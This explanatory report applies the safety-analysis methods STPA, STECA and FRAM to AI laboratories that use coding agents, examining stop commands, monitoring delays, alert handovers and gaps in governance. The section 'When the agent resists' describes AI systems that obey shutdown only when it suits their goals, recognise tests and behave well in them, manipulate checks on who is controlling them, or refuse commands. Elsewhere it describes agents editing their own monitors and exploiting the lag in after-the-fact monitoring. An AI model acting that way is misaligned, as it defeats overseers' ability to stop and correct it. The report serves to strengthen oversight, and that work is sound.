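All six are losses to the developer, and a regulator would probably begin with a different list. Carlucci and colleagues treat society as a separate stakeholder at a higher level, and argue that mixing the two levels would make the analysis too diffuse to be useful. This is a reasonable way to keep the task manageable, but it leaves out losses to outsiders. If an agent damaged an outside organisation's database, as happened in the tests at Irregular, the damage would appear only as a threat to the laboratory's reputation, revenue or legal position.

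Carlucci and colleagues also list eight hazards. The examples in the right-hand column are only illustrations.

| Hazard | How it might look |
|---|---|
| The AI has more permissions than its task needs | An agent keeps access to a database after finishing the task that required it |
| AI output enters company systems without effective independent checking | A reviewer skims a long change and approves it |
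| Only automated filters decide what monitoring data people see | A filter discards a true alert, and nobody looks at what it discards |
| Safeguards do not match the model's capabilities or autonomy | A new model starts work under rules written for a weaker one |
| The AI works on a problem beyond what staff have validated it for | An agent that staff tested on hour-long tasks runs for a day |
| The AI acts faster than people can detect and intervene | An agent deletes files before anyone reads the alert |
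| The AI influences the tests, monitors or training data used to judge it | An agent edits the code of its own monitor |
| Staff cannot safely shut the AI down or reverse its work | Other teams' services depend on the agent |

Analysts then invert each hazard to get a constraint on the system. Carlucci and colleagues write three constraints for every hazard, covering prevention, return to a safe state and recovery after a loss. If the hazard is an agent that acts too fast for its overseers, the first constraint is that oversight must be faster than any safety-relevant action. The second is that if oversight falls behind, the system must slow the agent down or withhold its output until oversight catches up. The third is that after a loss, staff must stop the agent, audit what it did, repair the harm and change the design before restarting it.

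### Who can stop the agent?

The second step is to draw the control structure. Carlucci and colleagues include three controllers. A software engineer can instruct the agent by chat, change its permissions or stop it. A safety and security oversight function can also stop the agent, or replace its output with a more trusted model's. The third controller is the agent itself, which the other two control. It controls the company's codebase by writing code and running commands.

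This gives seven kinds of command, few enough to analyse thoroughly. Carlucci and colleagues deliberately kept the diagram simple, because showing every monitor, test and approval would make it too dense for an exploratory study. But the diagram puts the automated monitors, the filters, the people who read alerts and the incident responders in a single box, so it does not show handovers between them, such as an alert waiting for someone to pick it up. It also leaves out contractors, because the system ends at the edge of the company. An analyst would have to redraw the structure to examine the arrangement with Irregular.

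It can also be hard to decide whether an AI tool is a controller. Rismani, Dobbe and Moon (2024) encountered this problem in *From Silos to Systems* when they adapted STPA to machine learning as PHASE (Process-oriented Hazard Analysis for AI Systems). One of the three case studies they used to develop PHASE was a Dutch program that warns doctors of sepsis in premature babies. The warning is feedback if doctors may ignore it, but if the hospital requires them to follow it, the program in effect controls them, even though its code is the same.

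Analysts also have to decide whether an AI monitor is a controller or a source of feedback. A monitor that only raises alerts supplies feedback to the oversight function. The one Anthropic built after the incidents at Irregular can itself block an action and end the task, so it is a controller. It doesn't have to wait for a person, but analysts then have to ask when it might stop a task it shouldn't or fail to stop one it should.

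The other two case studies were a Canadian system that learns to adjust insulin doses and a set of text-to-image tools. Rismani and colleagues drew separate diagrams for different stages of development and use in each of the three cases, nine in all. They found that people who train models often use data that another group collected earlier, with no feedback between the two groups. In the image case, staff might also lack time to set safety requirements before a launch. Rismani and colleagues added a type of loss scenario in which retraining, updates or wider use change what a system can do faster than the organisation changes its safeguards. This resembles Carlucci and colleagues' hazard of mismatched safeguards and applies strongly to a laboratory that replaces its models every few months.

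Rismani and colleagues had better access to the people doing the work than Carlucci and colleagues did. The lead author met two researchers monthly for eight months on the insulin case, and held eight interviews and a 15-person workshop on image generation. PHASE is good evidence that STPA can describe how people develop and use machine learning. But none of the three systems was an agent, so PHASE is only weak evidence about whether STPA can describe a program that works for hours and chooses its own next step.

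### Four ways for a stop command to be unsafe

In the third step, analysts ask when each command would lead to a hazard. Thomas describes a fixed form for the answers, which lists the controller, whether it provides the command, the command itself, the context and a link to the hazard. In his example, a car's computer shifts the gearbox into park while the car is moving. The same command is safe when the car is stationary, so the description has to include the context.

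There are four types of unsafe control action, and "stop this agent" illustrates them well.

**The controller does not give the command.** An agent is producing harmful output and the safety staff leave it running.

**The controller gives the command when it should not.** The safety staff stop an agent that is working normally. This could cause harm if the agent has deleted an old set of records but not yet written the new one, or if it leaves a shared resource locked. False alarms can also make people less willing to give or obey the next stop command.

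**The controller gives the command at the wrong time.** For example, the safety staff stop the agent after it has done the damage. Carlucci and colleagues also consider an engineer who stops it too early, before it is clear that the agent is unresponsive.

**The command lasts for the wrong length of time.** Carlucci and colleagues leave this column blank for all seven commands, which makes sense because ending a program is a single act. But a laboratory can also suspend an agent, and a suspension can end too soon. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of staff who take an AI system out of use, wrongly conclude that it is safe and put it back. If Carlucci and colleagues had modelled "suspend" as well as "stop", this danger would have appeared in their table.

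The analysis lists 22 unsafe control actions and links each to its hazards, so a reader can check the reasoning and sometimes find a gap. For example, it links safety staff stopping the agent too late to excessive permissions, unchecked output and mismatched safeguards, but not to the agent acting faster than people can intervene, which is the hazard that best describes the situation. The omission does little harm in a proof of concept, but a laboratory using such a list to choose its safeguards would need to correct it.

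### Why the command fails

The fourth step is to explain how each unsafe control action could happen, and how a safe command could still fail to prevent a hazard. Thomas divides these loss scenarios into four classes by where the control loop goes wrong.

| Class | Where the loop goes wrong | Example for "stop this agent" |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The controller decides badly despite correct feedback | A responder sees a correct alert but waits for a manager's approval |
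| 2 | The controller acts on wrong, late or missing feedback | The alert is still in a queue |
| 3 | The controller decides correctly, but the command does not get through properly | The responder's command reaches a different copy of the agent |
| 4 | The command arrives, but the process does not respond as expected | The agent stops, but a program it started keeps running |

Analysts start with these broad classes and then look for specific causes. The quick way is to ask experts why the controller would make such a decision. Thomas reports that experts on one real project needed less than 15 minutes to suggest several causes that involved no failure. Going through the parts of the controller one at a time is more rigorous.

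Suppose an alert correctly shows that an agent is copying passwords, and the responder does nothing. Thomas's list of parts suggests six places to look:

- **Responsibilities:** the responder's job may be to record alerts, while someone else stops agents.
- **Decision rule:** a stop may require two approvals.
- **Process model:** the responder may believe the agent is in a simulation.
- **Interpretation:** the responder may take the alert for another false alarm.
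- **Internal state:** the responder may be exhausted after a long shift.
- **Other inputs:** an engineer may have written to say that the task is authorised.

Each cause needs a different remedy, and making the monitor more sensitive would fix none of them. Showing this is the method's most useful contribution in a laboratory, where the obvious response to a missed incident is to add more monitoring. Thomas, assessing his own method, says that the formal procedure often catches flaws nobody knew about, but has more steps and takes longer to teach.

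Carlucci and colleagues had a language model write scenarios in all four classes for each unsafe control action. It produced about 250 scenarios, or roughly 11 per action. These were too specific to be useful for such a simple control structure, so a second instance of the model grouped them into general patterns, called archetypes. The paper's text gives about 30 archetypes, but its table lists 35. Ten involve poor decisions despite correct feedback, nine bad feedback, seven commands that do not get through, and nine a process that does not respond as expected.

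Using a language model to suggest ways language models might escape control is a little awkward, because the model may miss the same things as the agent under analysis. Carlucci and colleagues reviewed the output and present the archetypes as candidates. They warn that a model's help can skew which scenarios analysts consider. The grouping also seems to have lost some detail. One archetype describes a stop command that another controller has to relay, which adds delay, but the table links it to a stop that never comes and not to one that comes late.

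Eleven of the archetypes could explain why safety staff never stop a harmful agent. In five of these, the staff have correct information about the agent. These counts show how much of the problem could lie in the organisation, but not how often each cause would occur.

### Delay, missing feedback and diffused responsibility

Three of the archetypes deserve a closer look because ordinary management decisions can produce them.

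In a **procedural delay**, the controller knows what to do but the organisation takes too long to let it act. A stop command prevents a particular harm only if

*time to detect + time to review + time to decide + time to carry out the stop < time until the harm*

In OpenAI's DNS incident, up to 18 minutes passed before anyone began to look, and deciding whether to stop and then stopping would take more time. Faster detection would not help much if the responder then needed an hour to find a manager.

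One remedy is to let the responder stop the agent first and seek approval afterwards, but this would cause more mistaken stops, which have their own dangers. Suspending the agent and preserving its work would be a better first response than ending the program, because the responder could reverse the suspension and would have less reason to hesitate.

Feedback is **missing or delayed** when the signal exists but does not reach the controller in time. The 30-minute delay in monitoring starts only when an interaction ends. An agent that acted every ten seconds would take 180 actions in 30 minutes. Some runs last a day. If a whole run counts as one interaction, the reviewer might not see a harmful action until many hours after it happened.

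Missing feedback can also change how people behave. Leveson and Thomas describe a flight simulator at the University of Graz whose brake pedals kept breaking, although the same pedals lasted in real aircraft. A real aircraft's nose dips slightly as it stops, but the simulator did not reproduce this, so pilots went on pressing. Better software would have solved the problem, which stronger pedals would only have hidden. Similarly, code reviewers who never learn which of the changes they approved later caused trouble may become too strict or too lenient without knowing it.

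**Diffusion of responsibility** occurs when each controller assumes that another is dealing with the problem. In the generic laboratory, both the engineer and the safety staff can stop the agent. The engineer may reasonably think that the safety staff have a monitor for this, while the safety staff may think that the engineer knows what the agent is meant to do. Giving both the ability to stop the agent can therefore make each less likely to use it. Irregular and its customers may have had a similar problem, since either side could have checked the network and neither did. The remedy is to specify who acts first and when the other must step in.

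### When the agent resists

Most of these scenarios do not require the agent to oppose its overseers. Barrett and colleagues pay more attention to causes within the AI itself. They use STAMP to study a single loop in which people control a system that contains an AI model. They consider only its everyday operation, not development, higher management or interactions between agents. Their table lists possible causes for this loop, which analysts can use as prompts in the last two steps of STPA.

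In one entry, about a kill switch, the AI has goals that its designers did not intend, and it obeys commands only when they support those goals or do not interfere with them. The staff may not expect this, because the AI recognised its tests as tests and behaved well in them. In another, an AI that checks who is giving it orders manipulates the check and treats its real controller as an impostor. Barrett and colleagues also consider an AI that refuses a command because it correctly sees that obeying would be dangerous. This case is especially difficult because the staff may be unable to tell in time whether the refusal is justified.

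Some of their causes are human. People may know they should switch a system off but be unwilling to, because the company earns money from it or other services depend on it. Carlucci and colleagues describe a matching archetype, in which the controller knows the safe action but would lose something by taking it. The two papers' agreement is not independent, because Fillingham worked on both.

To demonstrate their table, Barrett and colleagues applied it to an imaginary intelligence agency that uses an AI agent to look for bomb plots in chat messages. They found the table straightforward to use, but they invented the case themselves, so it is a weak test. They did not compare their approach with others and do not claim that it is the best. They also report that Mylius (2025) applied STPA to an AI system and identified causes that a less structured analysis might miss.

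Barrett and colleagues leave open whether the approach would work for an AI far more capable than the people controlling it. If nobody could control such a system, there would be no adequate control structure to draw. They reply that the analysis would still be useful if it led designers to recognise this and decide not to build the system. But the analysts would first have to notice that the control was missing, and a diagram with an arrow marked "stop" could just as easily reassure them. They therefore need separate evidence that the command works on an agent that resists stopping.

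### Gaps in the published rules

STPA begins with a control structure, so someone has to know what that structure is. With STECA, analysts look for gaps in the description of that structure. Carlucci and colleagues ran their analyses in parallel, but recommend that others do STECA first, then STPA, then FRAM, Hollnagel's method for studying normal variability.

STECA starts from a concept of operations, which sets out who runs a system, what they may do and what information they receive. AI laboratories do not publish one, so Carlucci and colleagues wrote their own, using companies' safety frameworks, reports on particular models, and Californian and European law.

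In the first pass, the analysts recorded each control relationship as a controller, a command, a controlled process and a feedback channel, and noted whether the sources stated each element, implied it or left it out. They did not count ordinary industry practices as missing just because they were unwritten, but they did ask who was responsible for them. In the second pass, they checked the resulting requirements against outside research, investigative reporting and whistleblowers' accounts. They judged each requirement to be evidenced, violated or unknown, and turned every unknown into a request for disclosure.

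The first pass produced 21 control relationships and about 50 gaps or inconsistencies in the description. The public documents are fairly detailed about monitoring, sandboxes and code review. Most of the questions about these controls concerned whether they were sufficient, such as whether reviewers could keep up with the amount of code. The documents are much less detailed about who governs the controls.

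Four control actions have no named executor:

- maintaining the policy on which sensitive resources the model may use
- assessing catastrophic risk from internal use and producing the quarterly summaries that Californian law requires
- pausing, restricting or rerouting a model when confidence in it falls
- reporting safety incidents to the regulator

Two controllers in the STPA model can stop a single copy of the agent, but the public documents don't name anyone who would pause the AI model across the company. An unassigned reporting duty could also cause long delays, which is one possible explanation for the gap between discovery and notification in OpenAI's Medicare portal case.

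Another gap is that the documents do not state who writes and maintains the rules for the four controls they describe: access controls, lists of commands that agents may run without approval, automated tests of security-relevant code, and sandboxes. Suppose that engineers add one command a week to the approved list, each for a good reason. Code review might find nothing wrong with any single addition, but after a year the agent could do much more than anyone had decided to allow, so someone needs to be responsible for reviewing the whole list.

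Carlucci and colleagues also find an imbalance in authority over deployment. They report that an executive-level safety officer may approve temporary internal use of a model before its full audit is complete, but that nobody is named as having the authority to reduce a model's use. Their own list of control relationships weakens this finding, because it includes the same officer's decisions on scaling, which cover authorising or restricting the scope of deployment. The gap is probably only that nobody has clear responsibility for pulling back a model already in use when something goes wrong. Their list also shows no feedback channel for either of the officer's decisions, so it is unclear how the officer would learn that an early approval had been a mistake.

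The laboratories may have these people and procedures even if they don't appear in public documents, as Carlucci and colleagues point out. Anthropic froze changes to its training environments in April 2026 and later paused its cyber tests, so somebody there had the authority to halt important work. The public record does not show whether that person could also withdraw a model in the middle of the night.

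The composite description could also make laboratories look more complete than they are, because it combines details from several companies. A control that only one company has described becomes part of the generic laboratory. A company could avoid both problems by running STECA on its own documents. Its staff could probably fill in many of the blanks within a day, and any that remained would be real gaps to fix.

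## How does FRAM model normal variability?

Staff at a laboratory may do the same job differently on different days, even if every control has a named person responsible for it. FRAM, Hollnagel's method, starts from these differences. Analysts describe how people usually do a piece of work and how each part of it varies, then look for combinations of these variations that could produce functional resonance.

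In a hypothetical case, a laboratory is running a security test of an AI agent overnight, and a monitor sends the on-call engineer an alert about the test. The engineer hands the alert to the next shift, which decides whether to stop the test.

### Four principles

Hollnagel bases the method on four principles, which he sets out in *A brief Guide on how to use the FRAM* (2018).

Hollnagel thinks that things go wrong in much the same way as they go right, whereas investigators often assume that an accident has a special cause they can find and remove. Suppose the engineer deals quickly with alerts that look familiar. This habit gets the team through its queue on most mornings, but on rare occasions it delays the response to a real alert. Banning the habit would also make it harder for the team to get through its queue.

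People make approximate adjustments to fit their work to the conditions, because no procedure covers every situation and because time, staff and information are usually short. Hollnagel's *An Application of the Functional Resonance Analysis Method (FRAM) to Risk Assessment* (2013), written for Sweden's radiation safety authority, argues that accidents would be much more common if people always followed the rules rigidly when something unexpected happened. The adjustments are usually close enough, partly because colleagues know what to expect and can compensate.

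**Outcomes can be emergent.** In Hollnagel's sense, an outcome is emergent if analysts cannot predict it from what they know about the parts. The variability of one function is rarely large enough to cause an accident, or even to count as a malfunction. But several functions can vary at once and together produce an effect out of proportion to the variability of any one of them.

The variations of several functions can coincide and reinforce one another. This is functional resonance, an idea Hollnagel borrows from physics. ICAO's *FRAM* (2024), a guide from the United Nations' civil aviation agency, gives the example of soldiers who march in step across a suspension bridge and set it swaying. People have regular habits and respond to surprises in recognisable ways, so analysts can anticipate some of the combinations. The analogy with physics is loose, because a handover has no resonant frequency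 to measure and two delays can do harm by coinciding only once.

Hollnagel also claims that FRAM has no built-in model of how a system works, since analysts don't decide beforehand on the system's levels, sequence or chains of cause and effect. This is slightly overstated, because the four principles are themselves claims about how things go wrong. But not fixing these beforehand does let analysts describe one person's task and a whole department's work in the same terms.

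### Describing the work as functions

Analysts first list the functions. They name each one with a verb, such as "to review the alert", and describe what people do in practice. Hollnagel suggests starting with four to six main functions, in any order, before describing any of them in detail.

They then describe each function by up to six aspects. In diagrams a function is a hexagon with one aspect at each corner.

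| Aspect | Meaning | Example: "to decide whether to stop the test" |
|---|---|---|
| Input (I) | What the function works on, or what starts it | The handover note, or the engineer's own assessment |
| Output (O) | What the function produces | A decision on the test |
| Precondition (P) | What must be true before the function begins | Permission to stop the test |
| Resource (R) | What the function needs or uses up while it runs | Test records and an explanation from the test's owner |
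| Control (C) | What guides or regulates the function | The stopping rule |
| Time (T) | Deadlines, durations and sequence | A limit of one hour |

Only an Input starts the function, although a Precondition is easy to mistake for one. The next shift's permission to stop the test is a Precondition, which is met as soon as the shift arrives. The Input is the note, because the shift has nothing to decide until somebody reads it. Control also includes informal pressure, such as a shared feeling that nobody should stop an expensive test without a very good reason. Analysts can leave out aspects that don't matter, but if they describe only Inputs and Outputs, they have an ordinary flow chart.

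Analysts couple two functions by giving the Output of one the same name as an aspect of the other. Free software called the FRAM Model Visualiser then draws the coupling. For example, "handover note" is the Output of "to hand over the alert" and an Input of "to decide whether to stop the test".

Every aspect of a function under study must also be the Output of some other function. Analysts therefore have to include work that everyone takes for granted. Hollnagel's example is a pot of instant noodles. The cook has to wait two to three minutes and gets that figure from the lid, so the model needs a function for reading the lid. In the laboratory, the next shift needs an explanation from the test's owner, the engineer who set it up. The model therefore needs a function called "to explain the test", which might not appear in anyone's job description.

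The model would grow forever if analysts applied the rule without limit, because the owner's explanation depends on the owner's training, which depends on the trainers, and so on. Hollnagel prevents this by dividing functions into foreground and background. A foreground function is one whose variability may affect the outcome. Analysts assume that a background function stays constant during the activity, so they do not need to describe what it depends on.

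In the laboratory, the foreground functions are reviewing the alert, handing it over, explaining the test and deciding whether to stop it. Planning the rota, writing the stopping rule and raising alerts can be in the background. Treating the monitor as constant is a simplification that fits an AI model less well than an alarm bell. A constant function can also be flawed, as the stopping rule could be wrong in the same way every day. If the study covered a year instead of one morning, managers might change the rule several times, and analysts would have to move rule-writing to the foreground.

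To gather all this information, Hollnagel recommends interviewing the people who do the work, at their workplace if possible. His suggested questions include how they respond to interruptions, what they do when information is missing, and which undesirable conditions they have got used to. He advises interviewers to ask about ordinary days, because people may leave out their everyday habits when the subject is an accident.

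### How the work varies

In the second step, analysts describe how each function's Output varies. If two engineers work in different ways but produce equally good assessments at the same time, the difference doesn't count as Output variability.

An Output can vary because of the function itself, as when the engineer is tired, or because of the surroundings, as when a manager wants the test finished. It can also vary because an earlier function delivered something late or vague. Hollnagel considers this third source the main one, and it is the basis of functional resonance. He starts by assuming that people's work varies often and by large amounts, that an organisation's varies slowly but also by large amounts, and that technology is fairly stable.

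The simplest way to describe variability in FRAM is by the timing and precision of a function's Output. An Output can come too early, on time, too late or not at all, and it can be precise, acceptable or imprecise. Precision depends on what the next function needs. A precise Output needs no adjustment, while an acceptable one needs some. An imprecise Output is incomplete, ambiguous or misleading, so the person receiving it has to spend time interpreting or checking it. The handover note "Probably the known false alarm" might be precise enough for a colleague who had been there all night but only acceptable for someone who has just arrived, so analysts need to know who will read a note before they can rate its precision.

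Hollnagel's Swedish report offers a way to estimate variability beforehand. Analysts rate eleven working conditions, including staffing, training, communication and time pressure, as adequate, inadequate or unpredictable. A table converts each rating into likely variability. Hollnagel tried this on the Ringhals nuclear plant, which was combining the organisations of two reactors. He rated four of the conditions that affect planning as inadequate just after the change. Two of these, training and time pressure, pointed to high variability in the plans.

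The case is more an illustration than a test. The plant's documents described planning so briefly that Hollnagel modelled only planning and training, and he could not trace how a late or incorrect plan would affect the rest of the plant.

### A morning on which every step is acceptable

The third step is to look for resonance. A FRAM model contains all possible couplings, but only some of them operate in any one situation. Analysts therefore create an instantiation, a version of the model for particular circumstances. If the alert comes at three in the morning, the on-call engineer reviews it and decides alone, and the handover plays no part. If it comes at 07:40, twenty minutes before the shift changes, the decision depends on the handover note.

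| Time | Event | The team's limit |
|---|---|---|
| 07:40 | The monitor reports that the agent has connected to an unfamiliar outside address | |
| 07:50 | The engineer opens the alert | 15 minutes after the alert |
| 07:58 | The engineer writes "Probably the known false alarm, worth a check" | End of shift, 08:00 |
| 08:20 | The next shift reads the note | 30 minutes after starting |
| 08:50 | The agent breaks into another organisation's system | |
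| 09:10 | The test's owner replies that the address is not part of the test | 15 minutes after starting work at 09:00 |
| 09:12 | The next shift stops the test | One hour after reading the note |

Everyone meets the time limits, but the test still runs for 22 minutes after the break-in. Part of the problem is that apparently nobody had compared the limits with how quickly an agent can do harm. If the next shift had read the note at 08:30, the limits would have allowed it to wait until 09:30.

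The rest comes from how the functions affect one another. Because the note is reassuring, the next shift deals with two other alerts first and then waits for the owner instead of stopping the test. If the engineer had written "I cannot explain this connection", the next shift would probably have stopped the test within minutes of reading it. If the alert had come two hours earlier, the engineer would have had time to trace the address. If the owner had started work at eight, the answer might well have come before the break-in.

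Couplings can also damp variability. A shift that always paused a test when it saw an unexplained connection would have made up for the vague note. On most mornings the note would even help, because the alert would be false and the next shift could safely deal with more urgent alerts first.

After the break-in, an investigator could draw the same causes as a fault tree, with an AND gate joining the vague note, the late hour and the absent owner. FRAM may have an advantage before an incident, because analysts can ask how a vague note would affect the next shift without first classifying the note as a failure.

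Analysts still have to think of the right combination. Hollnagel suggests looking first at functions with many couplings. In one of his models, for example, a hospital's check of a patient's identity depends on five earlier functions and affects three later ones. In the laboratory, this approach would lead analysts to the decision on stopping the test. But counting couplings only helps them choose where to look, and they have to work through the possible variations themselves.

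### Scoring the couplings

Hollnagel's version of FRAM is mainly qualitative. He wrote in 2018 that there was no generally accepted way to quantify variability. *A Monte Carlo evolution of the Functional Resonance Analysis Method (FRAM)* (Patriarca, Di Gravio and Costantino, 2017) had already proposed a method, to help analysts decide which couplings to examine first. It gives every Output one score for timing and another for precision.

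| Score | Timing | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | On time | Precise |
| 2 | Too early | Acceptable |
| 3 | Too late | Imprecise |
| 4 | Not at all | Wrong |

The product of the two is the variability of the Output. Each coupling then has one factor for timing and one for precision. A factor is 2 if the coupling amplifies the variability, 0.5 if it damps it and 1 if it has no effect. A last factor represents the circumstances:

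*coupling score = timing × precision × timing factor × precision factor × scenario factor*

Here are plausible scores for the laboratory on an ordinary morning, when the scenario factor is 1.

| Coupling | Timing | Precision | Timing factor | Precision factor | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engineer's assessment → handover | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Handover note → decision | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
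| Owner's explanation → decision | 3 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 6 |

The note has a precision factor of 2 because a vague note makes the next shift wait. The owner's explanation has a timing factor of 2 because the next shift does nothing until it arrives. The explanation scores 3 for timing because it comes too late for the decision, although the owner was punctual. An analyst who judged timing by the owner's working hours would score it 1, and the coupling would fall from the top of the list to joint last.

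To find the scenario factor, experts list the working conditions that matter and rate how much variability each one causes in the scenario (1 for none, 2 for low, 4 for high). They also rate how strongly each condition affects the function that produces the Output (0, 0.5 or 1). They multiply each condition's two ratings and average the results. The scenario factor is this average, or 1 if the average is lower.

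Suppose the experts list two conditions, workload and faults on the test servers. On a busy morning without server faults, the factor for the handover is (4 × 1 + 1 × 0) / 2 = 2. If the engineer's review is equally exposed to workload and the owner's explanation is not, the three scores become 4, 8 and 6, which puts the handover note at the top.

Patriarca and colleagues set the threshold for a critical coupling at 24. An Output would reach this threshold if it was late (3) and acceptable (2), with one amplifying factor (2), in a moderately difficult scenario (2). All three couplings in the laboratory score well below 24, even on the busy morning. Analysts using fixed scores would therefore mark none of them as critical, although the chain they form ends in a break-in.

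Patriarca and colleagues partly deal with this by replacing fixed scores with probability distributions. For an Output that is usually on time, they assign probabilities of 70, 15, 10 and 5 per cent to scores of 1, 2, 3 and 4. For one that is usually acceptable, the probabilities are 5, 70, 20 and 5 per cent. They then run a Monte Carlo simulation, in which a computer draws scores at random 1,000 times. They treat a coupling as critical if its score exceeds 24 in more than 5 per cent of the draws.

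The figures for the handover note can be worked out by hand. On the busy morning, its precision factor and scenario factor multiply to 4, so its score exceeds 24 whenever timing times precision exceeds 6. If timing and precision vary independently, this happens 8 per cent of the time, and the coupling is critical. On an ordinary morning, the score exceeds 24 only when timing and precision both score 4, which happens 0.25 per cent of the time. Assuming independence may understate these frequencies, because a hurried engineer is likely to write notes that are both late and vague.

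Patriarca and colleagues first applied the method to runway incursions, in which an aircraft, vehicle or person is wrongly on a runway. Their model had 24 functions, with scores from three experts, and they used it to compare six scenarios. One coupling linked communication between pilots and controllers to a pilot starting to cross a runway or intersection. It never exceeded the threshold in the easiest scenario, but exceeded it in 77 per cent of draws in the hardest, which combined highly variable controller performance with a major disruption such as a blackout. Patriarca and colleagues recommended monitoring everyday radio traffic, including whether people use full call signs.

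These percentages are the shares of draws in which a score exceeds a threshold that experts chose, not accident probabilities. The 8 per cent for the handover note does not mean that 8 per cent of handovers go wrong. The score can range from 0.25 to 256. The multiplication counts a late Output as three times as bad as a punctual one. The categories are in a sensible order, but nobody has shown that this ratio is right. If the experts had scored lateness as 2, the owner's explanation would have tied with the handover note on the ordinary morning.

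Adding an irrelevant condition wrongly lowers the scenario factor, because the formula divides by the number of conditions. If the experts listed a third condition that had no effect on the handover, the factor for the busy morning would fall from 2 to 1.33. The note would then exceed the threshold in under 2 per cent of draws and would no longer be critical.

A laboratory can still use the scores to rank couplings within one analysis, as long as the same people apply the same scales throughout. It should not use them to compare itself with another laboratory or to show that a risk is acceptably low. Patriarca and colleagues used their results to set priorities for investigation, and left validation on real data to later work. *FRAM to assess performance variability in everyday work* (Patriarca, Di Gravio and colleagues, 2017), a railway study from the same year, also based its distributions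 on experts' judgements. To estimate a real probability, a laboratory would need records of many handovers, including how clear each note was and how long the next shift took to act.

### Monitoring and managing variability

In the last step, analysts propose ways to monitor and manage the variability. *FRAM* (Hollnagel, 2017) lists indicators, barriers and design changes. ICAO describes the general strategy as amplifying the good effects of variability and damping the bad ones.

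The laboratory could usefully track how many alerts are still open when the shift changes and how often the next shift has to wait for a test's owner. Both could rise for weeks before an accident, while the count of missed time limits stayed at zero.

Managers could damp the variability by overlapping the shifts by fifteen minutes, so that the engineer could answer questions, or by adding a line to the handover form for anything the engineer cannot explain. Letting the next shift pause a test without waiting to hear from the owner would probably help most, because it would protect against both a vague note and a late reply.

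Tighter rules could also make things worse. If managers required a full investigation of every alert before handover, the engineer might leave other alerts unopened to finish one that was almost certainly false. The delay would move from one function to another. Analysts should therefore add each proposed change to the model and retrace the couplings before recommending it.

ICAO warns that FRAM requires detailed information about the system, that its diagrams need explanation, and that keeping the scope consistent takes time even for experienced analysts. It considers the method unsuitable for quick decisions during busy operations, so FRAM would not help the engineer at 07:50. But ICAO also suggests that FRAM is probably better than other systems methods, including STPA, for modelling in detail how an existing operation works. A laboratory could try it on its alert handovers with modest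 effort, since these happen every day and the people who do them are available to interview.

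## What does FRAM find in a laboratory that uses an AI coding agent?

Carlucci and colleagues applied FRAM to the same generic laboratory that they had analysed with STPA, this time assuming that the controls work as designed. They asked whether ordinary variation in the work could still leave people unable to check, reverse or stop what the agent does, and found four ways it could.

FRAM is meant to describe work-as-done, but Carlucci and colleagues built their model from public documents and did not observe any laboratory. They present the four patterns as candidates for a laboratory to check against its own records, and don't rank them because the data needed to do so are not public. Anthropic has published figures and admissions relevant to the patterns, though it did not collect them to test FRAM.

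### Six functions and their couplings

The model covers a single coding task and has four foreground and two background functions. In the table, a pull request is a proposed change to the codebase, with a description, that needs approval before it is added.

| Function | Who or what performs it | Outputs | Where they go |
|---|---|---|---|
| Development | Developer | Task prompt, approvals during the session, pull request | Agent (prompt and approvals), integration (pull request) |
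| Agent's work | AI agent and the software that runs it | Code with an explanation, session logs | Development (code and explanation), monitoring (logs) |
| Integration | Automated tests, AI reviewer, human reviewer, deployment tools | Updated codebase, deployed code | Agent (codebase), monitoring (deployed code) |
| Monitoring | AI monitors and human analysts | Risk score | Integration |
| Infrastructure | Platform engineers | Computing power, file and network access, logging tools | Agent, monitoring |
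| Policy | Safety staff, managers, platform and security teams | Standing instructions, permissions, review rules, alert thresholds, coding standards, training | All four foreground functions |

The foreground functions can all vary widely without failing. One developer writes a prompt that spells out which data the agent may touch, and another writes a single line. A developer may read each action before approving it or approve actions without reading them. Carlucci and colleagues cite a 2025 statement by Anthropic that developers often auto-approve some code changes and simple commands. The agent's code may be sound or subtly wrong. The agent may also give a misleading explanation without intending to deceive, for example because it has wrongly judged a security check to be redundant.

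Some evidence supports the FRAM model's division of work between developer and agent. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 sessions with the company's programming tool. Users typically made most of the decisions about what to do, while Claude made most of those about how to do it. Claude also did more work per instruction for users who knew the subject better, so expert developers may have fewer natural points at which to check the agent. However, the users came from many occupations, and a laboratory's own engineers may work differently.

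Carlucci and colleagues deliberately kept the model small. They left out deadlines as a separate aspect, although they consider deadline pressure a cause of terse prompts and hasty approvals. They included no function for incident response. The monitor's score goes only to integration, so the model can't show an alert waiting between two shifts or an engineer stopping a run. A laboratory that wanted to study such events would need to add functions like those in the alert-handover example.

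### Why integration and policy matter most

Integration has four sources of variability: the developer's pull request, the agent's code and explanation inside it, the review rules and the monitor's score. The reviewer has to use all four to decide whether to accept or reject the change.

Integration deserves attention because a change that passes this point becomes part of the company's systems. The number of couplings would not have singled it out, since in Carlucci and colleagues' table seven outputs feed the agent and only three feed integration directly. The four sources are also less independent than Carlucci and colleagues say. The developer's endorsement depends partly on the agent's explanation, and policy shapes the work of the developer, the agent and the monitor as well as the review.

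In a hypothetical example, a developer's prompt does not mention that customer records are off limits. The agent widens access to a database to make a test pass, and explains that the test needs it. The rules require only one reviewer for a change of this size, and the monitor has not yet produced a score. The reviewer reads the explanation, sees that the tests pass and approves the change, which is ordinary review work. A more precise prompt, a stricter rule or an earlier score might each have prevented the mistake.

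Policy affects every foreground function at once, because safety staff and managers set the coding standards for developers, the permissions for the agent, the rules for reviewers and the alert thresholds for monitors. A lax policy can weaken all the checks for months, whereas a tired reviewer weakens only one for an afternoon. When all the checks are weak, later ones no longer make up for earlier ones.

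Treating policy as constant is reasonable for a task that takes hours or a day. Policy changes over longer periods, and Carlucci and colleagues move it to the foreground when they discuss drift, but their table still lists no inputs for it. To study why policy changes, an analyst would have to add inputs such as complaints about false alarms and requests for exceptions.

### When the monitor's score arrives after the merge

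Anthropic and OpenAI both say their main monitoring of internal agents happens after a session ends. Suppose a session ends at 14:00, a reviewer approves the change at 14:20, and the monitor's score arrives at 14:30. The reviewer was prompt and the monitor ran on schedule, but the score came too late to influence the decision. The reviewer relied instead on the developer's endorsement, the agent's code and explanation, and the standing rules.

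A late score still has some value because staff can reverse the merge. By then, though, the code may have run and other agents may have read it as context for their own tasks, and reversing the merge undoes neither. Anthropic accepts in its April 2026 risk report on Claude Mythos Preview that monitoring after the event is unsuitable against actions that nobody can undo.

A laboratory could fix this by holding each merge until the score arrives. With a 30-minute scoring delay, that could delay each change by up to half an hour, so the laboratory might hold only changes that affect permissions, security or the monitors.

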